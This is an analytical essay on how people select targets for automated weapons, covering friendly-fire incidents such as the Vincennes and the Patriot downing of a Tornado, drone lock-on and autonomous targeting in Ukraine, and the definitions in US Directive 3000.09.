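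In the last minute before the launch, Rogers also heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, when it was actually climbing steadily through 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. Navy medical advisers suggested the operator who made these reports was already convinced that the track was an F-14 and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The inquiry also thought the operator might have read out the distance as the height, or that listeners might have mistaken the distance for the height. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the correct height available on the console but relied on colleagues.

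A mix-up of track numbers may have contributed. Bode and Watts write that the computer changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 and gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The inquiry ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131 on the data link, but that does not rule out an operator calling up the old number. The inquiry's timeline shows that one did so for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Another operator later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 knots, though this may be a coincidence.

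Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway. Without the F-14 label, the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", flying straight at the ship and not responding to warnings. If Crowe was right, the lack of evidence that the track was harmless was enough for Rogers to fire, whether or not he believed it was a fighter.

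### The Tornado and the missile symbol

On the Vincennes, the computer displayed a wrong label that people had produced, whereas in Kuwait in March 2003, a Patriot computer produced the wrong label itself.

A British Tornado was returning to its base in the early hours of 23 March, local time, and had just begun to descend. The Patriot computer sorts tracks by flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. It displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF challenge, got no answer, and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator.

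According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the computer's criteria were far too broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. A descending jet therefore fitted the criteria. The Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power without a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted alternative, though an IFF set without power would presumably not have answered in that mode either.

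The crew's check added less evidence than it seemed to, because the computer had already counted the aircraft's silence as a sign of a missile. When the crew challenged the aircraft and got no reply, they may have treated that silence as a second reason to fire, separate from the computer's label.

An object's failure to answer an identification challenge was also weak evidence that it was a missile, because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If 1% of the friendly flights failed to answer a challenge, there would be 410 silent friendly flights, or about 46 for each missile. Almost all the evidence that this object was a missile therefore had to come from its flight path, and the criteria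 for flight paths were too loose to provide it.

The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. The British board of inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and it is hard to justify waiting to a crew that believes a missile is coming. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

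### An F-16 attacks a Patriot radar

The day after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports Central Command's account that the battery's radar locked on to the F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and that the F-16 fired a radar-homing HARM, which damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt.

The radar was tracking the F-16, and the missile went to that radar. The error was about whose radar it was. The Defense Science Board says the aircraft fired at what was believed to be an enemy missile system. The type of radar might have shown whose it was, but a pilot who expects a missile at any moment has little time to check.

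The pilot may still have been right about the danger. The Washington Post, quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003), reported that the battery had apparently prepared to fire. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on other aircrews that Patriot radars had locked onto. These crews dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called radar aircraft to get the battery to break its lock. They treated the radar as a threat even though they knew or suspected it was friendly.

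### The Gettysburg and two returning jets

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed.

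The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch in the cruiser's control room changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. They saw unknown contacts, although they should have recognized the aircraft as friendly from several other pieces of data. Task & Purpose reports that the ship also had faults in a second system for locating and identifying friendly units. According to one account of the report, cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

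An operator can learn something from a missing IFF reply only if the equipment that sends the query works. The Patriot crew in Kuwait could not have known that the Tornado's IFF had failed. But the Gettysburg's fault was in the cruiser's own equipment, and an operator who knew of it would have had good reason to disregard the missing reply.

The investigators judged the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", whereas the 1988 inquiry found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information available. Circumstances partly explain the difference, since Rogers was in a gunfight and facing an aircraft from an Iranian airfield, while the Gettysburg was escorting the carrier to which the jets belonged. Even so, the cruiser had operated with the carrier's group for only seven of 45 days, according to Defense-Aerospace. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also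 blamed a lack of "forceful backup" on board, the naval term for colleagues speaking up firmly when they think something is wrong. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning of possible friendly fire, but Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw what was happening too late to use it.

### Has automation left the operator only a brief approval?

Bode and Watts argue that accidents like those of 1988 and 2003 are not simply human error. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied several that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. As computers took over detecting, tracking and classifying, they write, operators changed from controllers into monitors. Operators now have little to do for hours, then seconds to judge a conclusion the computer reached on its own. They may not know how the computer sorts tracks or where it tends to go wrong,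 and so are inclined to trust it. They can only quickly approve or veto its decision. Hawley, whom Bode and Watts quote, thought that in practice the requirement for human control might amount to little more than "a warm body" at the console.

They add that armed forces have worked this way for decades, so governments may have come to regard a brief approval as adequate control before the UN has agreed on any standard.

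The Tornado case supports them well. The Army had cut operators' training between the two wars with Iraq because it so trusted Patriot's automatic mode. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at following all the aircraft around them.

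It is debatable whether anyone selected the Tornado's signal. Bode and Watts say the United States used Patriot in both wars in automatic mode, which lets the system fire without further human action once an operator has set it to "ready". An attack made that way would be sensor-determined targeting with a person watching. According to the British summary, however, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, so a person at least approved the attack.

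The Vincennes fits the argument less well. Its crew did a lot of interpreting, and did it worse than the computer. Bode and Watts reply that the system gave its operators too much to absorb under stress. This is plausible, since the large screens didn't show altitude, and Crowe recommended showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But this is a problem with how computers present information, and a better display would fix it without giving the operator a larger part in the decision. Since the study is about failures, it also cannot show how often a brief approval is good enough, or how often an operator's veto has prevented an accident.

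The inquiries contain evidence for the opposite view, that automated identification can prevent errors. The Vincennes's computer had the correct height, speed and civilian code throughout, and the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The British board found that a Mode 4 reply, which is automatic, would have prevented both the false label and the launch in Kuwait. The Gettysburg's operators lacked reliable automated identification.

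A correct reply can identify an aircraft as friendly, but no reply can prove that it is hostile. The Vincennes's system could not identify aircraft types, so even with perfect data, someone on board would have had to infer from the aircraft's climb and civilian code that it was an airliner. The frigate USS Sides had no such system, but some of its crew took the track for a civilian flight, and its captain judged it no threat. Unlike the captain of the Vincennes, he was not manoeuvring in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

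In 2003, two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even rare mistakes make up a large share of the engagements. To bring that share down to 1% with the same nine enemy missiles, Patriot could have made only one such mistake in about 450,000 flights.

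Neither a better computer nor a better-trained crew is likely to reach that figure alone. Two checks could reach it if their failures were independent, but in Kuwait they were not. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, giving operators more control, and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft. The combination is sensible because a corridor gives the crew evidence that does not depend on a working IFF set.

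### What a person must know to select an object

In one sense Rogers did select an object, because he chose the aircraft behind track 4131 and the missiles hit it. But nobody on the Vincennes chose to attack an airliner. Choosing a signal counts as choosing the thing destroyed only if the person knows, rather than correctly guesses, what sort of thing is producing the signal.

Bode and Watts propose three conditions for human control: operators should understand how the system works and its weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's conclusions. These are good conditions, but an operator could meet all three and still not know what a particular symbol stands for, because that depends on the evidence about that symbol.

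The evidence has to come from the same object as the signal, and the Mode II reply received on the Vincennes probably did not. It also has to make the other possible identities of the object less likely. An aircraft that flies towards a ship and does not answer the radio may be an attacker, but it may also be an airliner whose route passes over the ship and whose crew is busy talking to air traffic control. The operator also has to know which equipment is working and what information the computer has already used. Otherwise, a missing reply may seem to confirm a label that the computer partly based on that same missing reply.

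How much evidence a person needs to identify a target depends on what else is likely to be in the area. A position and a heading may be enough to identify a warship on a stretch of sea that civilian ships have left. They were not enough to identify a missile over Kuwait in 2003, when there were thousands of friendly flights for every missile.

A crew under attack may have no time to find out more. It may still be justified in firing, as Crowe thought Rogers was, and whether it has met the legal duty to verify a target is a separate question. But the crew has chosen to shoot at anything that behaves in a certain way. This is close to using a target profile, except that a person compares the object with the description. If the crew only approves the computer's label, the computer makes that comparison too, and the people who wrote its criteria may have more influence than the crew over which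 aircraft the missile destroys.

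## Does a drone locked on to an object in its video picture work the same way?

A drone with video lock-on works much like a homing missile, but its pilot chooses the target from a picture instead of a symbol. Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. Jamming or a hill often cuts the radio link just before the drone reaches its target. With lock-on, the pilot marks an object on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone keeps steering it towards that object after the link fails.

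### From the pilot's mark to the impact

The Ukrainian military calls this function last-mile navigation. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a typical attack. The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches the video for a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock, and the software then takes over the steering. In one system, one program finds the object again in each new picture while another flies the drone. The pilot may still be able to make small corrections, for example towards a weaker part of a tank, but nobody can correct the drone or call it off once the link to it fails.

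Lock-on can help even without jamming. CSIS reports that the pilot's signals can lag by two or three seconds. A lorry at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot who steers at the lorry on the screen is aiming at a place it has already left. Software on the drone avoids this delay because it works from the current picture.

The simplest software stores an image patch, the small block of pixels around the pilot's mark. It searches the next picture for the block most like the stored one, steers the drone towards it, and repeats. The object grows and turns in the picture as the drone gets closer, so the software has to keep updating the stored patch, and this lets errors build up. If the lorry is beside a hedge, each update might replace 2% of the patch with hedge. At 25 pictures a second, half of the original patch would be gone after about 1.4 seconds, and the hedge might soon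 be the best match.

Something like this may have happened to a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which the drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns aside at the last minute and hits a pile of debris. The footage doesn't show whether the software drifted or something else went wrong.

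More advanced software classifies the object it follows. Developers train a neural network on many pictures until it can label part of a new picture as a truck, a tank or a person. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes lock-on modules, told the Kyiv Independent in *AI drones in Ukraine* that one of the biggest changes in its software was the ability to recognise a target as it passes through shadows or tree lines. A truck in shadow may no longer match the stored pixels, but the network can still label it as a truck.

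Recognition also makes a drone that is following a lorry less likely to end up in the hedge. But if two lorries pass each other, both fit the label, and the software has to tell them apart by position, movement and details of appearance. If it fails, the drone hits the other lorry, which may be a civilian one. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a human, but not a soldier from a civilian. The pilot has to make that judgement before marking the object, and it protects civilians only if the drone stays on that object.

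### A picture instead of a symbol

The same camera supplies the picture in which the pilot marks the lorry and the data the software uses to steer the drone. Unlike the officer's missile in the strait, the drone therefore has no second sensor that must find the target again. In this respect, video lock-on resembles a missile's lock-on before launch, even though the drone is already in the air.

A clear picture also shows the pilot things that a radar symbol leaves out, such as whether a vehicle is a bus or an armoured carrier, though it does not show whether a lorry is carrying ammunition or food. Clarity depends on the camera and the distance. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat for automatic systems, but a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. A pilot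 who locks on from far away may be marking a dark shape on a road without being able to tell what it is.

The flight after lock-on is usually short. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds and a full kilometre in 36. The envelope is therefore small, and the pilot's information is only seconds old when the drone strikes, compared with ten minutes for the position in the shipping example. People can still walk up to the lorry in those seconds, and a pilot who has lost the link cannot see them or turn the drone away.

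The pilot sees a lorry, but the software has only a block of pixels or a labelled region of the picture. The pilot selects this signal just as the officer selects a radar return, and the attack can likewise fail if the pilot makes a mistake or the software drifts off the marked object.

### How widely armies use it, and how often it hits

Russia introduced machine vision on the Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated drones with it in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In November 2024, *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor, described dozens of Ukrainian systems in use on only a small proportion of the country's drones. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built.

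Use has grown since then. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Smart weapons* that Ukrainian forces now use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, that over 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones, and that it wants the technology on every drone at the front. These figures cover designs and companies, so they don't show how many such drones are in use. The ministry also reported 105,800 successful drone strikes in January 2026 and 200,218 in June, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026), but those totals cover drones of every kind and don't show how many strikes used lock-on.

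The most widely quoted hit rates come from CSIS. Front-line operators told its researchers that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed in only 10 to 15% of missions, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. CSIS says autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to 70–80%, and reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These hit rates and drone counts are consistent. If every drone has the same independent chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by that chance, which is about eight drones at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. A skilled pilot who hits 40% of the time needs 2.5 drones on average, so lock-on helps an expert much less than a beginner.

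| Who reports it | Without lock-on | With lock-on | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Research that includes interviews with officials and manufacturers |
| Azhnyuk, a manufacturer | 20% | 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade that uses his products |

Neither row is a controlled comparison. Pilots may choose to lock on when they have a clear view of a large target, and such attacks would succeed more often even without the lock. Success is also loosely defined. CSIS explains that forces expect a drone to strike within a "reasonable" radius, so it probably hits the tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point.

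A Ukrainian drone pilot with the callsign Bandera told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" and performed poorly with a vehicle on uneven ground. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Lock-on probably raises the hit rate, since it removes two well-known causes of failure, the lost link and the delay, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

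A hit rate also doesn't measure how often drones strike something that nobody marked, which is the most important number for judging whether a person chose what was hit. If 80% of locked-on drones hit their targets, the other 20% may have crashed in a field or struck something unmarked.

### When the software finds the object

Developers can extend the same software from following an object to finding one. Each extension reduces what the person specifies.

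| What a person specifies | What the software does |
|---|---|
| One object, marked in live video | Follows it |
| One object, approved from those the software has highlighted | Finds candidates, then follows the approved one |
| One object, shown in earlier photographs | Finds it again, then follows it |
| A site and a class of object | Picks an object of that class at the site |
| An area and a class of object | Searches the area and attacks what matches |

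Recognition software on a drone can highlight objects for the pilot to approve. The pilot still picks a particular object, so the weapon still counts as one that attacks a signal selected by a person. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that its Avengers Labs platform, which analyses video streams in a command system in much the same way, detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown and takes 2.2 seconds to detect an item. With that detection rate, a pilot who looks only at highlighted objects would overlook the other 30%. The 70% figure also doesn't count false alarms, which a hurried pilot might approve.

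The American company Shield AI and Ukraine's Iron Belly have tested a system in which a reconnaissance drone photographs a target from every side and sends the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which uses them and its own camera to find the target. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which the target was a civilian car used for practice. Rain blurred the camera and sent the drone off course for some 20 minutes before it found the car. Such a system could extend the drone's self-guided final approach to a hundred kilometres or more. It would also bring back the weakness of lock-on after launch, because the car might have driven off by the time the drone arrived, and the drone could mistake a similar one parked nearby for the target.

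**Choosing within a site.** On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials and drone experts say that people had programmed it to fly to that station and then choose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

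The investigators found no antenna on the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, adds that none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but not that it chose a target, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The drone's code is stronger evidence that it chose a target. Ukrainian officials say the onboard computer was unencrypted and that they could tell from its code which kinds of target the drone could recognise. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia, which made the computers, confirmed the model, but the account of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side.

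The three deaths are weak evidence about how well the software selects targets, because the drone crashed into a wall on its way to the station, and a human pilot might have hit the same wall. People had also chosen the station, a civilian place, before the software could select a target.

Russia's V2U drone appears to search an area and select its own targets. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that it is probably a fully autonomous system used in combat, because Ukrainian analysts found none of the parts an operator would need to control it, and observers reported that it selected targets independently. In May 2026 the mayor of Kharkiv blamed V2Us for 15 attacks on 11 petrol stations in one week, according to Gwara Media's *Russia attacks 11 gas stations in Kharkiv over week, mayor says* (2026).

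Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, has examined many Russian drones, including one described in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that could find and attack targets on its own. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he says people can give such a drone an example of what a warehouse looks like, then tell it to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it finds. This example is a target profile, and the drone searches for a match as the Harpy does for radar emissions, so no person picks the specific building. Beskrestnov says Russia has now put AI on Molniya drones along the entire front, though this estimate comes from Russia's adversary.

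### Ukraine's Hornets and a policy on the final decision

The Hornet, an American-made attack drone, is the clearest Ukrainian example of a weapon that may either attack a target selected by a person or select its own. Ukraine uses it against supply lorries far behind the front. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) attributes that figure, which covers three months, to a defence source. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 55 strikes on supply vehicles in April and 130 in May, by drones of several types. BBC News' *Ukraine using AI drones to strike vital convoys supplying Russian troops* (2026) confirmed footage of at least 14 incidents in one week. One cannot calculate a hit rate from these numbers, because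 they cover different months and weapons, and armies publish only some of their videos.

In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov Corps said that units divide a road into sections and send drones along them "in hunting mode". Intelligence staff specify which types of vehicle and cargo have priority. The drone's software can recognise a type of target and attack it without the operator, which the officer said allowed the unit to launch several drones at once. But under the corps's policy, only the operator may decide to strike.

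If the crews follow that policy, an operator picks each lorry and the drone attacks a human-selected signal; otherwise, the same drone on the same road is using sensor-determined targeting. The officer was slightly inconsistent about the policy, saying at one point that a person "usually" takes the final decision and then that the decision should be the operator's "exclusively". The satellite links on many of these drones make the policy practicable, since an operator can watch the video from far away, but a jammed or broken link would make it harder to follow.

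Outsiders have little means of checking whether a person or the software picked the target. A video of the impact looks the same either way. France 24's reporters found it very difficult to establish what part AI plays in the decision to strike (*How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, Modern Ghana). The maker declined to comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not answer their questions.

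Ukraine has also tested drones that nobody supervises. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that its forces were testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza notes that no deaths from those attacks have been reported. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a *New Scientist* report that, in an earlier test, a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

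### Does lock-on protect the pilot's choice or help to remove it?

On a single flight, lock-on helps the drone reach the object that the pilot has seen and decided to attack. Without it, a jammer could send the drone and its explosives somewhere nobody chose. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the drone can carry on after it loses contact, but a human operator makes the final decision on the target. Homing missiles have worked on the same principle for decades.

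Lock-on can be seen as a step towards removing the person's choice of target, because developers plan to build on it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian developer, told CSIS that last-mile guidance was the first of its five stages towards full autonomy, and that it was already testing automatic targeting. CSIS thinks this road map reflects the general approach of Ukrainian companies. The technical step is small, because software that follows a lorry by recognising it already has much of what it needs to search for one. The steering works the same way whether a pilot or a program chose the target. CSIS writes that last-mile guidance can take over once a target is identified, "whether via ATR [automatic target recognition] or manual operator input".

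Some Ukrainian developers deny that they are heading towards full autonomy. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm was not pursuing it, and pointed out that Tesla had worked on self-driving for ten years without making a product that people could be sure of. The newspaper judged full autonomy "well out of reach". The Molniya and V2U attacks of 2026 weaken that forecast but do not refute the reasoning behind it. Recognising a propane tank at a known petrol station is far easier than telling a soldier from a civilian in a street, and an army can field a drone that does only the former without caring much what else it hits.

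Supporters of more autonomy argue that a weapon that can examine its target before striking is safer than a shell, which cannot. Kramer reports both this argument and rights groups' objection that such weapons leave machines to interpret the law. The comparison with a shell is fair for lock-on, because a person chooses the target and the drone uses its camera to follow it. It is less helpful for a drone that searches for targets itself, because a gunner has at least chosen where the shell should fall.

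Russia and Ukraine have also turned to drones that defeat jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable. Radio jammers cannot block the signal in the cable, so the pilot keeps the picture and the controls until impact. The cable would often be the better option if the only aim were to preserve human choice. But it occupies a pilot for the whole flight, and Ukraine has roughly one soldier for every three of Russia's, while pilots on both sides have become prime targets. Software that takes over for the last kilometre frees the pilot a few seconds early. If it also finds the target, it frees the pilot altogether, and Azhnyuk hopes this could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100".

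## Why does United States policy call these weapons semi-autonomous, and is that a loophole?

Under United States policy, a drone locked on to a marked lorry and a missile fired at a selected warship are both semi-autonomous, because a person picks the target and the weapon then guides itself there. Most American autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. Whether this exemption is a loophole depends on how much searching a weapon may do after a person has picked its target.

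### Two definitions

The policy is Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. Under the original, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by a person, even if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps both definitions almost word for word.

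The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has to keep control only over which targets are selected. The weapon may detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target.

Both versions also mention "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch missiles, such as the one the officer fires in the strait. These count as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability" that when the seeker switches on, only the selected targets are in its acquisition area. The safeguard therefore depends mostly on the crew, who might, for example, fire only on a recent position or wait until a ferry has moved away.

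This clause requires crews only to maximise a probability, and in a crowded strait even the best achievable probability may be low. It also applies only at the moment the seeker switches on, so it does not cover a ferry that arrives ten seconds later. Because the definition depends on what people intend, a missile that sinks the ferry is still semi-autonomous, and the department calls the result an "unintended engagement".

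### Lost links and hand-steered munitions

The 2012 version had a special rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles and aircraft. If the communications link weakened or failed, the weapon was not to select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could continue towards the lorry its pilot had marked, but could not look for another.

Work quotes this rule as if it applied to all semi-autonomous weapons, leaving out the words that limit it to unmanned platforms and lost communications. It never covered a missile fired from a crewed ship. The 2023 version omits the sentence, though the change may matter little in practice. A drone designed to look for a new target after losing its link would have an autonomous mode, which requires review by senior officials under the 2023 version. The same officials could have approved an exception under the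 2012 version.

Neither version applies to munitions that an operator guides manually. The department's examples are laser-guided and wire-guided munitions. A fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies until impact is probably exempt. If the pilot switches on a lock and lets software steer, the drone probably becomes a semi-autonomous weapon. The boundary is not obvious, because a laser-guided bomb also steers itself, towards a spot of light that someone keeps on the target. The crew of a Sparrow III similarly keeps a radar beam on the target, so one could argue that the Sparrow is exempt too.

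The directive also excludes mines. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them. It has been described as an autonomous weapon, but a new mine of this kind would not need the directive's senior review.

### The 2023 version and the order to rewrite it

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, such as a particular flotilla; a class or type does not count |
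| "Target selection" | Determining that a target is to be attacked | Identifying a target for attack |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area |
| Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | No explicit rule | Senior review, with some exceptions |
| Lost communications | A rule for unmanned platforms | No such rule |
| Munitions an operator guides manually | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |

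Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls the new definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification, because the term had caused considerable confusion (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). Under the new wording, an officer who launches a missile to sink any frigate of a certain model has not selected a specific target group, so a missile designed for that use is autonomous.

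The new wording on target selection is harder to interpret. A missile that picks one ship out of several seems to identify a target for attack, which would make the missile the selector. Yet the policy still allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets. The two passages are consistent if a person selects the ship to attack and the missile identifies which object is that ship.

A 2017 amendment to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) only updated titles and references. A larger revision is now due. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the updated directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest public text.

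The revision could make the policy on homing missiles looser or stricter. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of a hasty update if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Hegseth had already told the department in January to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that links sensors, targeting and weapons, which is close to Anna Turek's proposal for Article 36.

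### Gubrud's objection

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the physicist Mark Gubrud (2015) argued that the semi-autonomous category lets through the weapons that people should worry about. Apart from target selection, a semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one. The 2012 directive did not specify how a person selects a target, so it might be by name, type, location, appearance or behaviour. A commander can also select a target before the weapon has found anything, then send the weapon to look for it. A weapon sent on this "hunting mission", as Gubrud calls it, still counts as semi-autonomous.

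Gubrud's main example is the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was then entering production. A promotional video by its maker, Lockheed Martin, showed the missile avoiding unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet, identifying one ship among several and planning its final approach, all without contact with a person. The video is poor evidence of what the missile can do in combat. In December 2013 Gubrud asked officials at a robotics event whether the missile was autonomous and got no answer. The *New York Times* reporter John Markoff later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous, but the Pentagon did not publicly explain what would have made it autonomous.

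Like the Harpy, such a missile compares sensor data with stored data and attacks if the match scores above a threshold. Gubrud points out that designers cannot set the threshold at complete certainty, because the missile would then never attack. He concludes that using such a missile always means handing part of a fatal decision to a machine.

Gubrud would instead call any weapon autonomous once it operates without further human intervention. He argues that if the weapon does what its user intended, "it just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". This rule is easy to apply but very broad. It covers even a missile that locks on to a lone warship before launch, when the crew firing it knows exactly which ship it will follow. Gubrud accepts that many existing weapons would count as autonomous, and proposes listing the types that a treaty should restrict or leave alone. States would then have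 to argue about each type, which would bring back much of the disagreement over definitions.

### Replies to Gubrud

Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz answered Gubrud in a series of exchanges in 2015. By Gubrud's account, they would define semi-autonomous weapons as those meant to attack only targets that "a human has decided are to be engaged". They wanted to focus on the person's decision and to avoid the word "decision" for what a weapon does, because it raises murky questions about machine intelligence and free will. They also pointed to the Wren, a German Second World War torpedo that homed in on the noise of a ship's propellers. They argued that if such weapons are autonomous, armed forces have used autonomous weapons for so long that the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing".

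The argument from history shows that a ban on every weapon that homes without supervision would cover much ordinary military equipment. It does not show that a submarine's crew chose the ship their torpedo hit, since the torpedo might have homed on another ship if that ship's propellers had been louder. Gubrud answers that the controversy is about future weapons.

The argument about decisions is better, but it covers only the attacks that go right. If the officer orders an attack on one warship and the missile sinks that warship, the officer decided what would be sunk, however much the missile calculated on the way. When the missile has to distinguish the warship from nearby ships, its calculation determines whether the officer's decision is carried out.

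Work distinguishes the weapons by when the target is chosen. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, while an autonomous weapon selects its own target after activation. This is the strongest of the replies because it separates the officer's missile from the Harpy with a test that a crew can follow.

But Work does not apply the test consistently. He lists the anti-ship Tomahawk of the early 1980s as an autonomous weapon. Crews fired it at an enemy ship along a known bearing with an estimated range. If the missile did not detect a target at the end of its flight, it searched the whole area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. The crew had chosen a ship before activating the missile, so the order of events makes it semi-autonomous. Work must be treating the search itself as what makes the missile autonomous, which is close to Gubrud's point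 that an earlier choice by a person does not settle whether a weapon is semi-autonomous.

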